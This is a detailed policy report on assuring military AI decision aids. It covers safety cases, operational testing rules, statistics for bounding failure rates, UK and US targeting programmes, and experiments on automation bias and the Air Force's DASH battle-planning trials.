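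The top claim holds only in a stated operating context, which specifies who may use the system, where and when. This claim is too broad to test directly, so the writers divide it into narrower sub-claims until they can support each one with a test result, an analysis or a record. A good case also lists the reasons to doubt each sub-claim, so a reader can see which part of the argument fails if a particular test is flawed.

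The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) applies this approach to the learned component of a system. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage adds part of the argument and its supporting evidence. For an aid that recognises vehicles, the scope stage would link the model to a hazard, such as labelling a civilian lorry as military. The requirements stage would turn that hazard into an error limit, and the later stages would show that the data, the trained model and the installed system meet that limit. AMLAS mainly covers the learned component, so most of the evidence about the crew must come from the safety case for the whole system.

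Kapusta and colleagues organise the work into three phases. In the first, "prepare for assurance", developers describe the system, define the claims and decide what evidence will count and who will judge it. Doing this before testing makes it harder to loosen a limit after a bad result. In the "establish" phase, developers test the system, fix the problems they find, test the fixes and submit the case for acceptance. In the "maintain" phase, which lasts as long as the system is in use, users monitor performance and report incidents, and developers reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear.

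One reason to gather the evidence into a single safety case is that specialists can each approve their own part and still miss a danger. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose software is approved by security testers and whose mechanical parts are approved by a safety board. Neither group has checked whether a pattern stuck on an object could cause the robot's image classifier to mislabel it and the robot to move unsafely.

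### A safety case for an aid that finds vehicles

Suppose an army wants an aid that examines drone video and recommends attacks on enemy military vehicles. The stated context is daylight over open farmland, with one type of camera flown at 300 to 1,000 metres. A trained crew has at least two minutes for each decision and a second source of information, such as reports from ground troops.

The top claim is that the crew will approve attacks on fewer than one in 2,000 of the protected vehicles (civilian, medical and friendly) that the drone films. All the numbers, including the test results, are invented for illustration.

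| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Data coverage: the verification videos include every listed vehicle type, season and camera height | An inventory of 2,000 protected and 1,000 military vehicles, filmed separately from the training videos | Few camouflaged or burnt-out vehicles, and no refugee convoys |
| Error rates: the aid recommends attacking at most 1 in 100 protected vehicles and misses at most 1 in 10 military ones | A separate team counts 8 wrong recommendations and 70 misses | Six of the 8 wrong recommendations involve the 200 pickup trucks carrying pipes or ladders |
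| Confidence scores: about nine in ten vehicles that score 0.9 are military | A comparison of scores with correct labels, in traffic where one vehicle in five is military | Military vehicles may be much rarer on other roads |
| Operator performance: crews refuse at least 95 per cent of wrong recommendations and approve at least 90 per cent of correct ones | Simulator trials with planted errors | Planted errors may be easier to spot than the aid's own |
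| **Hardest to support.** Behaviour outside the stated context: the aid withholds its recommendations | Trials at night, in snow, in smoke, over towns and with an unfamiliar camera | Nobody can list every unfamiliar condition |
| Updates: no unit receives a new version until it passes the old tests and some new ones | Release records and test results | Developers may tune new versions to tests they have seen before |

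The top claim appears to hold. The aid wrongly recommends 8 of 2,000 protected vehicles, or 0.4 per cent, and crews approve at most 5 per cent of wrong recommendations, so there is at most one mistaken approval per 5,000 protected vehicles.

A pickup loaded with pipes may look like a rocket launcher to the crew as well as to the aid. If crews approve half of the six wrong recommendations for pickups and 5 per cent of the other two, about 3.1 of the 2,000 protected vehicles will be attacked, or one in 645. The top claim then fails, even though the aid met its error limit and the crews passed their trials. The army could bar the aid from recommending pickups, but the aid would then miss those that do carry rockets. The army should also repeat the crew trials using mistakes the aid has made.

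The meaning of a score depends on the mix of traffic, as it did over the airfield. On a road full of refugees where only one vehicle in 100 is military, a vehicle scoring 0.9 would have about a 27 per cent chance of being military. The safety case should therefore limit this claim to the kind of traffic in which the scores have been checked.

### Why behaviour outside the context is the hardest claim

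The UK Ministry of Defence requires projects to show that AI behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside its intended context, but concedes that nobody is likely to be able to identify them all. Passing tests at night, in snow and in smoke is weak evidence that the AI will behave safely in conditions the testers did not foresee.

Engineers can make part of the claim much easier to support by restricting where and when the system gives recommendations. The directive requires measures that limit a system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function. The drone already measures its position and height, and a light sensor can detect dusk. A few lines of ordinary code could switch off recommendations when these readings fall outside the permitted values, and engineers could test that code thoroughly.

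No instrument on the drone registers the remaining changes, such as a new kind of camouflage or farmers starting to drive abandoned army lorries. The army can rely only on the crew and their second source to catch these. The claim about operators is also difficult to support, because no simulator reproduces combat, but examiners can at least choose representative crews and measure how often they make mistakes. Examiners cannot sample unforeseen conditions, so an honest safety case would mark this part of the claim as unsupported. The official deciding whether to approve the aid would then have to accept the risk knowingly or refuse.

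### When the supplier writes the case

A company that has spent years developing an aid has a strong incentive to show that it works and little incentive to look for cases where it might fail, such as pickups carrying pipes. Army staff may not want to find those cases either if the army has already announced a delivery date. The safety case then becomes a justification for a decision already made.

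In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod only a few years earlier, but it missed the danger that the official review later blamed for the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

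The newer rules do not remove this temptation. Kapusta and colleagues let developers set the criteria by which others will judge the system. They also tell developers to repeat the "establish" phase until they obtain acceptance, and list no step for permanently rejecting the system. In its cover note to JSP 936, the British ministry writes that an AI concept is much more likely to be deliverable safely than inherently unacceptable. That may be true of AI in general, but it is a poor starting assumption for an assessor examining a particular aid.

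One response is to have someone independent assess the case. The British directive recommends an independent ethics assurance mechanism for large or risky projects but does not require one. Formal independence may also achieve little. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, whose work Haddon-Cave also criticised. An assessor needs access to the aid and the raw test data, and time to run new tests, because someone who sees only the finished document can judge little more than how well it is written.

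Another response is to require counter-evidence in the safety case. If the contract pays the assessor to search for failures, and the case must list every failure under the claim it weakens, the official will have a record of those failures when signing. JSP 936 partly does this by requiring developers to disclose known errors, but a developer can comply without searching hard for them.

Neither measure helps much unless someone can refuse deployment. The British ministry formally has this power. Its staff must not adopt an AI system if the problems of assuring it present too much risk, and they must halt a system already in use if severe harm is occurring. Each organisation also appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that its projects are properly assured. But this officer belongs to the organisation that wants the aid, and must also manage trade-offs between ethical risk and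 military effectiveness. The power to refuse would be more credible if it belonged to someone outside that organisation and anyone who overruled a refusal had to record the reasons.

An official who refuses to approve an aid can be biased too, because people tend to blame her for an accident with an aid she approved but not for deaths that a rejected aid would have prevented. The safety case should therefore also estimate the harm from going without the aid.

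### Asgard and the Digital Targeting Web

These safeguards matter now because Britain is buying decision aids in quantity. The British Army's Project Asgard uses AI to link sensors with weapons such as artillery and rockets, so that commanders can find and strike targets faster, according to *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group critical of such systems. The group's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* cites the Army as saying that Asgard has introduced a data system for soldiers on foot, a long-range attack drone and a network to speed up targeting. The Army has tried Asgard in an exercise in Estonia.

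In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop decision-support software for Asgard over four years. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that they include Anduril, Helsing and QinetiQ, and that Asgard has more than £1 billion in funding. The contracts cover the "Decide" part of the ministry's "Sense-Decide-Effect" cycle.

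Asgard belongs to a larger effort called the Digital Targeting Web. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) describes digital services that will combine data from many sources into shared pictures of the battlefield in near real time. In a hypothetical example from POST, Parliament's research office, a ship detects drones approaching a British base and destroys some of them. Data on the rest go automatically to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat.

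*Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes the web as a broad concept that unifies separate capabilities rather than a single system. That makes a safety case harder to write. A case for the vehicle aid would not cover what happens when its label enters a shared picture and a second aid, whose developers never saw the drone video, uses that label to rank targets. JSP 936 requires projects to consider failures that cascade between systems. Because the web keeps changing, the ministry would need a case for each connection as well as each aid, and a rule that systems always pass on a label with its source and any recorded uncertainty.

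Outsiders cannot tell whether such safety cases exist. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* lists further military AI programmes, including Startle and SyCoiEA for the Royal Navy and Spotter and Odyssey for Defence Intelligence, and reports that the ministry has refused to give details. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing and more transparency. It also describes an August 2026 agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. This data could fill some gaps in an aid's training. But both armies in Ukraine use Soviet-designed tanks, so recognising a tank's type would not be enough to identify which side it belongs to.

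The approving officer's role may also shrink. The ministry says publicly that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". Yet Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that British defence officials are considering lifting the requirement that people always choose the targets. In the vehicle example, if the crew could no longer refuse recommendations and every wrong one led to an attack, the force would attack one in 250 protected vehicles, up from one in 5,000 in the original estimate.

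There is pressure to measure success by speed and volume. The government's 2025 defence review promised a tenfold increase in lethality within ten years. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* argues that the human and organisational side of targeting has received far less attention than the technology. According to the UK Defence Journal, the paper accepts that a goal such as a set number of targets in a set time can increase lethality, but warns that it may squeeze out human judgement.

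A count of mistaken strikes would be a natural counterweight, but only if someone records them. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, alleges that the ministry fails to record civilian harm. If he is right, Britain cannot properly carry out the "maintain" phase for any aid that recommends targets. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 strikes hit civilian vehicles but the force learns of only two. Its recorded error rate will be 0.2 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent, and developers may retrain the aid on the other 18 as successes. To prevent this, the force would have to keep the video, the aid's recommendation and the crew's decision for every strike, and compare them with later reports from people on the ground, including hospitals, journalists and relatives of the dead.

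## Testing AI decision aids before and after deployment

Testing is meant to find faults in a decision aid before they hurt anyone, while records of mistaken strikes help a force correct the same faults once the aid is in use. The United States divides testing into developmental testing, which checks whether a system meets its technical specification, and operational testing, which checks whether ordinary crews can carry out a mission with it in conditions close to combat. An aid that labels 99 per cent of recorded tracks correctly could pass developmental testing but fail operational testing because its labels appear too late for crews to use.

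### Who performs the tests

In the US Air Force, the 96th Test Wing in Florida is the main organisation for developmental testing of command and control systems. Separate agencies within each armed service conduct operational testing. Above them, the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans of programs on its oversight list. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) attributes the office's creation to concerns that the services were testing weapons inadequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed.

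The Air Force traditionally finished developmental testing of an aircraft before it started operational testing. An aircraft that passed operational testing could go to operational units, and one that failed went back to its developers. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) that this sequence does not work for AI. A deployed model will meet conditions that its training data did not cover, so developers have to keep retraining it and testers have to keep testing it. In 2023 the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for doing so.

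### What the guidance requires for AI

According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks explain how. The Department of Defense's main rules for operational testing of AI are in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

The manual's most valuable rule requires four data sets. Developers use one to train the model, another to tune it and a third, which they share with the testers, to check the result. The testers keep the fourth, which the developers never see. It must share no examples with the other three, and it must include faulty inputs and situations unlike those in training. But this set may consist of synthetic data, and testers build it from existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning, so it may lack any kind of attack that the planners never imagined.

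Testers must also evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. Each program also needs a plan for monitoring the system after deployment and criteria for when to test it again. The manual sets no maximum error rate. It excludes generative AI until test methods mature, although testers must plan for "hallucinations", a fault of generative models. It therefore does not cover the language-model assistant that worried Probasco and colleagues.

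Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined how well the guidance works for a program office. They took a fictional "Targeting AI", which recommends targets from images, radar and intercepted signals, through the planning phase of the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway and compared it with a conventional flight planner. They rated the guidance on testing as explicit, though much of its AI-specific content is in supplementary documents that an office could overlook. The guidance only partly covered the other four subjects (data, traceability, upkeep and human oversight). Without clear triggers for renewed approval, an office might treat a retrained model as a routine software update.

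A single analyst made these ratings, and the list of documents leaves out Manual 5000.101. That manual requires criteria for new tests, so the gap is narrower than Lugo and Davis suggest, but it remains because each program chooses its own criteria.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI. Otherwise testers may not know about "hidden AI" that needs different tests. CNAS also wants developers, testers and operators to keep revising their performance measures together, because a system with a good technical score may not perform well on a mission.

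### Cuts to the operational test office

Less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut of about half the staff at the office that had issued it. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work. The memo limits the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. A defense official told DefenseScoop that it previously had 82 civilians and 12 military staff.

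*Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (2025), a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, reports that the office also lost its authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise. This could hurt AI testing in particular, since few testers specialise in it. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reports that Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, and that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called them "dangerous".

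The services' own agencies still run operational tests, but now with less outside oversight. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the test office had reduced the number of programs on its oversight list in 2025. GAO asks whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of programs outside the major category, including classified ones. Decision aids are a good reason to do so, because the office's legal duty centres on programs above certain cost thresholds, and software that influences thousands of engagement decisions may fall below them.

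### What 3,000 trials without a failure can prove

If an aid fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers who have seen no failures can find the highest failure rate that would still produce this result 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a decision aid completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate, p, is close to 3/n for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is one in 100 after 300 such trials and one in 1,000 after 3,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would then need more than 4,700 trials to support a bound of one in 1,000.

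Good aids often fail such a test. An aid that fails on average once in 2,000 trials fails half as often as the requirement allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without failing. Its developers will be tempted to fix the last error and try again. But repeated attempts also help bad aids pass. An aid that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 5 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, and about a 19 per cent chance of passing at least once in four. A contract should therefore set the number of attempts in advance and count all of them.

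The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which simulator runs often aren't. Testers may create 3,000 runs by making 100 small variations of each of 30 scenarios. If the aid handles one variation correctly, it will probably handle the next one correctly too. A standard correction gives the number of independent trials that the runs are worth:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

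Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 275 independent trials, and the upper bound is about one in 90. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only 30, and the bound is about one in ten.

Trials must also resemble actual use. If one friendly aircraft in 100 has a broken transponder, and the aid labels 5 per cent of those aircraft hostile but makes no other mistakes, its overall error rate is one in 2,000. A random sample of 3,000 friendly flights would include about 30 aircraft with broken transponders, and the aid would have a 21 per cent chance of labelling all 30 correctly. If battle damage then raised the share of broken transponders to one in five, the error rate would rise twentyfold, to one in 100, without any change to the software.

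Enemy tactics are a harder problem, because an enemy chooses which cases the aid will face. If one flight pattern fools the aid half the time, attackers who discover it will use it repeatedly, however rare it was in the test sample. The summary of a 2025 workshop by SERC (2025), a university research centre that works for the Pentagon, calls for stress tests that deliberately search for failures. (The organisers wrote the summary partly with Google's Gemini.) An aid needs both stress tests and random sampling. Stress tests can reveal a weakness that a random sample would miss, but they cannot provide a failure rate, because the testers picked the cases.

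### Measures beyond average accuracy

Testers should break down error rates by type of target and by condition. Six types of aircraft in four kinds of conditions make 24 combinations. Showing an error rate below one in 100 for each would take 300 error-free trials per combination, or 7,200 in all. Testers who can't run that many should concentrate on the combinations where a mistake would kill the most people or those with the least training data.

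Some errors are also more serious than others. Slides in *Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI* (2023), from the DEVCOM Armaments Center, an Army weapons laboratory, describe a "safety score" with separate weights for false positives, false negatives and the two kinds of correct answer. To set the weights, a buyer must state how many missed attackers are as bad as one friendly aircraft labelled hostile. However, a single score does not show whether all the mistakes involve the same type of aircraft.

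An aid is calibrated if users can take its confidence scores at face value. To check this, testers group tracks by score and count how many in each group were hostile. The figures below are invented.

| Score for "hostile" | Tracks | Actually hostile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 | 600 | 60 (10%) | None |
| About 0.5 | 300 | 150 (50%) | None |
| About 0.9 | 100 | 70 (70%) | 20 percentage points |

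A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the groups' gaps, weighted by the number of tracks in each. Here it is only 2 percentage points, but the whole error lies in the group with the highest scores, where officers are most likely to fire. A requirement should therefore limit the gap among tracks that score above the threshold for a hostile label.

Robustness tests measure how well an aid performs when its inputs are bad. The Department of Defense requires testers to consider corrupted training data and inputs that an enemy has designed to mislead the model. Testers can also remove a growing share of the radar updates and plot the error rate. If errors rise slowly, crews may have time to notice. If errors jump once a fifth of the updates are missing, the aid should stop giving labels before that point. Its confidence scores should fall as the data get worse, because a score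 that stays at 95 per cent when the aid has little data will mislead users.

Finally, testers should measure how well the crew and the aid perform together, and compare the result with the crew alone and the aid alone on the same cases. Out of 1,000 friendly aircraft, the crew alone might engage eight, the aid alone might label five hostile, and the crew with the aid might engage six. In this example, the aid has reduced the crew's mistakes by two, but the crew has also overruled it at least once when it was right. A test report needs to include all three figures because each comparison suggests a different remedy.

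### Thirteen questions for buyers

Buyers have to decide what to test before they sign a contract. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) turned ethical principles into requirements to help buyers decide. Their employer, CNA, is a research centre that works for the US Navy.

They collected 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents, including military doctrine, campaigns against autonomous weapons and studies of facial recognition. They then removed duplicates, concerns that were neither legal nor ethical, and concerns that nobody could test or act on. This left 565 "risk elements", each worded as a question. They sorted these into 13 groups with one main question each and asked military specialists to review the result.

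| Group | Main question, in short |
|---|---|
| Terms and concepts | Do developers, commanders and operators use the same words in the same way? |
| Legal accountability | Is a person accountable for every component at every moment? |
| Degree of autonomy | Can users adjust it as their tolerance for risk changes? |
| Necessity of autonomy | Does the military advantage justify the risk? |
| Command and control | Can commanders keep control, or make the system safe if they lose it? |
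| Protected people and objects | Will any be present? |
| Logs before delivery | Can the buyer trace the data, software and hardware to their origins? |
| Logs in operation | Can investigators reconstruct what happened? |
| Human-machine teaming | Does the design make use of human judgement? |
| Test adequacy | Do the tests reflect the complexity of expected operations? |
| Training | Do all those involved understand the system well enough to avoid misuse? |
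| Duration and area | Could conditions change during a long or distant mission? |
| Civil and natural rights | Have developers removed biases that would treat people unfairly? |

Stumborg and colleagues did not rank the 565 questions, because their importance depends on the mission. How often a concern appears in the literature is a poor guide to its importance. For example, only two of the documents mentioned recognising an act of surrender. Buyers discard the questions that don't apply and divide the rest into essential and desirable requirements. Commanders take on the remaining risks and can use the same list as a checklist before an operation.

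A buyer can turn a question such as "Can the system recognise a red cross?" into a contract requirement by rewriting it as "The system shall recognise a red cross." This is better than a principle such as "responsible AI", but a contractor could claim to have met it after one success on a clear day. The buyer still has to specify a success rate and conditions, such as recognising the red cross on 99 per cent of ambulances filmed from up to 1,000 metres in daylight, rain or dust. The list of questions leaves out purely technical risks, so the buyer also needs a hazard analysis.

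### Controls after deployment

The first control limits where, when and for what purpose units may use the aid. Army equipment needs a formal release before it goes to units, and the process that the DEVCOM Armaments Center describes requires a new evaluation for any use outside the equipment's intended role. Units should therefore not use an aid tested against aircraft to label drones until it has been evaluated for that purpose.

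Software can also try to detect unfamiliar inputs, the task that Johnson assigns to metacognition. This works better the more unfamiliar the input is. A detector attached to a model trained on military vehicles will probably flag a photograph of a coffee cup. A new type of lorry is a more likely input in war, but it is much harder to flag because it shares most of its features with familiar types. The US guidance sets no minimum detection rate.

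False alarms limit how useful such a detector is. If 20 of 10,000 tracks are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will raise 517 alarms, of which 18 are real. Crews who have to investigate about 29 alarms to find each real case will soon stop investigating them. Test results should therefore include the detector's false alarm rate as well as its detection rate for unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones.

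A gradual change may show up only in the error rate over many tracks. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, a monitoring team needs roughly 1,000 tracks with confirmed identities to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Radar operators can often confirm an airliner's identity within the hour, but the team may never learn who was inside a bombed building.

All of this depends on logs. The National Academies recommend that platforms record sensor data in a form that developers can use for retraining. Commercial systems usually send such data over fast, permanent connections, which units near the front may lack. Some retraining and retesting may therefore have to happen in the field, and 20 batteries could end up with 20 different models. For this reason, the logs have to record which model produced each label and which data trained that model. Lugo and Davis warn that without these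 records, a program's staff may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from a software flaw, poisoned data or a compromised model.

Every update needs a new test, because retraining can damage abilities that the old version had. An efficient method is to run both versions on the same tracks and examine those where they disagree. If the new version corrects 12 errors and makes five new ones, it makes fewer errors overall, but all five new errors may involve medical helicopters. Crews also need retesting when the pattern of errors changes, because they may have learned to doubt the old version's labels in bad weather and will not know when to doubt the new version's. Testers also need fresh data to support claims of very low error rates, because developers gradually adapt their models to any test set whose results they keep seeing.

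Incident reports should cover near misses as well as deaths. If a crew rejects a hostile label and the aircraft proves to be friendly, nobody is hurt, but the same error could kill someone next time, so other units using that version of the aid need to know about it. A related weakness, raised by GAO, is that the test office relies on a contractor's repository for its digital test data. Congress may need to act if the Pentagon is to have its own.

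Units also need to know in advance when to stop using an aid. A program could suspend a version after any confirmed attack that followed its advice and hit a friendly or civilian target, or when more than 2 per cent of its labels prove wrong in a month. The Department of Defense wants fielded systems to be able to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Crews should practise these changes, because withdrawing an aid can also be dangerous, as it was when the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire in 2003.

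### Release first or test first?

Hegseth argues in his memo that unnecessary oversight slows the delivery of good weapons. A version of an AI system that spends a year in testing may also be out of date when it arrives, because only use in the field supplies data on the enemy's current tactics. At the 2025 workshop that SERC summarised, Matthew Kuan Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, described work on a faster route for buying AI that would keep the same assurance.

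The first argument for independent testing is that suppliers have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own systems, which also weakens the safety cases they write. POGO adds that operational tests, unlike technical specifications, show whether a weapon is useful in combat.

Whether testing an aid before release saves more lives than releasing it at once depends largely on how quickly the force would notice a bad aid. For example, crews might make four mistaken engagements a month without an aid. A new aid has an 80 per cent chance of reducing this to two a month, and a 20 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that raises it to 12 a month. Three months of testing would reveal the flaw, but crews would make 12 mistakes in the meantime. If the force releases the aid at once and withdraws a flawed version after a month, the expected number of mistakes over the three months is 8.8. If the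 flaw goes unnoticed for all three months, the expected number is 12, the same as with testing first, and any further delay in noticing it makes early release worse.

Early release is easier to justify for air defence than for attacks on buildings, because a force knows within hours that it has lost one of its own aircraft but may not learn about civilian deaths for months, if at all. Monitoring after deployment cannot replace testing beforehand when mistakes are hard to detect.

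Running the aid first without showing its labels to anyone would remove part of the conflict, because the unit could collect data from real operations without exposing anyone to the aid's mistakes. The National Academies describe how some makers of self-driving cars record the moments when the software and the driver disagree. An air defence unit could do the same with the aid and its crews. Trials with crews would still have to come before release, since running the aid this way would not show how crews respond to labels they can see.

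## Experiments with AI advice on targets and attack plans

Few experiments have tested how people respond to a machine's advice on military tasks. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft that were partly hidden, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing.

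Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate a rate of 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. They attribute the higher rate in the middle group to overconfidence among people who know only a little about a subject.

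Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because half of the advice was right. Participants also found the task very hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by accepting advice, so the 25 per cent may reflect good sense as much as automation bias.

Harder rounds raised the rate by three to four percentage points. These rounds differed from the easier ones in both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, and they always came last, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. Describing the adviser as well tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

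### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The last three rows below cover AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it.

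| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| "Rejected" right advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The gap between the cadets and the public in following wrong advice is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95 per cent intervals for the adjusted estimates do not overlap, at 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public.

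The last row probably overstates how often people rejected right advice, because its figures seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. A participant who kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed would then count as having rejected its advice. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, so this should have happened in about half of the rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions. That makes about 524 rounds with AI advice and 262 contradictions, but the paper reports 516 rounds. Its count for the public, 1,592, is also close to the expected total of 1,560 rounds with AI advice.

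If so, the figures also understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because a participant who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it. Assuming that participants were initially right as often as they had been in practice, wrong advice changed the minds of about 10 per cent of the initially correct cadets and about 35 per cent of the initially correct members of the public. Even the cadets would fail a requirement to refuse 95 per cent of wrong recommendations. These are rough estimates, and many members of the public who were initially right had probably guessed.

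Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. They write that Aegis correctly identified Flight 655 as an airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. According to Fogarty's inquiry, the system's altitude and speed data were correct, but the system did not identify the plane as an airliner.

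### What protected the cadets

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI made the cadets more careful, but concede they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. But once the analysis controlled for group, neither background in AI nor accuracy during practice predicted who would follow wrong advice. The analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a peak in the middle like the one in the larger survey.

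Other differences could explain the gap. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory course, 72 per cent of them were men, and they expect to use such systems in combat. The public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. This experiment therefore gives only weak support for requiring operators to take a course on AI. It would be better to require them to pass a test with planted errors, whatever course they have taken.

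The cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds against 4.6), while the description made little difference to the public (11.7 against 11.4). The paper's tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as these, so the ratio is more reliable than the levels. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in real use if the description were true. In the experiment, however, both advisers were wrong equally often, so believing the description did not help the cadets. People who pay attention to evidence of testing are also more easily misled by a supplier who exaggerates it.

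Both experiments probably underestimate automation bias among people who use an accurate aid every day. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has more reason to stop checking than a cadet whose adviser is wrong half the time. Neither experiment measured what happens when an aid fails to raise an alarm, as in Cruz and colleagues' drone swarm scenario.

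### Three rounds of machine-made plans

In the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams build planning aids for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force held three rounds in 2025, each on a different part of the work.

AFCEA, a military electronics association, describes the task in the first round. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim about the result. The other figures come from two official articles, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

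| Round | Task for the software | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Work out which actions against an object are possible, permissible and desirable | Seven times faster than people | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2 | Choose the best weapon for a target | Under 10 seconds | On par with people |
| DASH 3 | Produce full courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97 per cent viable for the best system, 48 per cent for people |

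Major General Robert Claude, who works on the Air Force's battle management program, was more cautious about DASH 2 than the official article. He told reporters that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes, but that not all of the software's plans would work. Its errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Claude blamed them on the teams having only two weeks to write their software. According to the Department of War, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

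Both accounts could be accurate. If people also chose unworkable options fairly often, software that made as many mistakes would be "on par" with them and still need checking.

Claims about speed depend on what the Air Force counts. By Claude's figures, the software finished 120 times faster than the people did, and Breaking Defense calculated from those figures that it produced plans at 400 times their rate. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, said it was 16 times faster. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) repeats Ohlund's figure.

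### Why DASH 3 looked better

The 70 per cent in the second round was the result for one algorithm that needed a correction, and the 97 per cent in the third was for the best system in a different task, so the two figures do not show that the software improved. A score of 70 per cent would also have beaten the human planners in DASH 3.

Choosing the best of several systems after the test also inflates the result. If seven systems each produce viable plans 80 per cent of the time and each submits 30 plans, the best of the seven will score about 90 per cent on average by luck alone. For a fair comparison, evaluators would report every system's score or test the winner again on new problems.

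The simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused trouble in DASH 2. Henley reports that staff added effects such as closed airfields by hand. A system could therefore score well without showing that it would choose the right sensor for a cloudy day.

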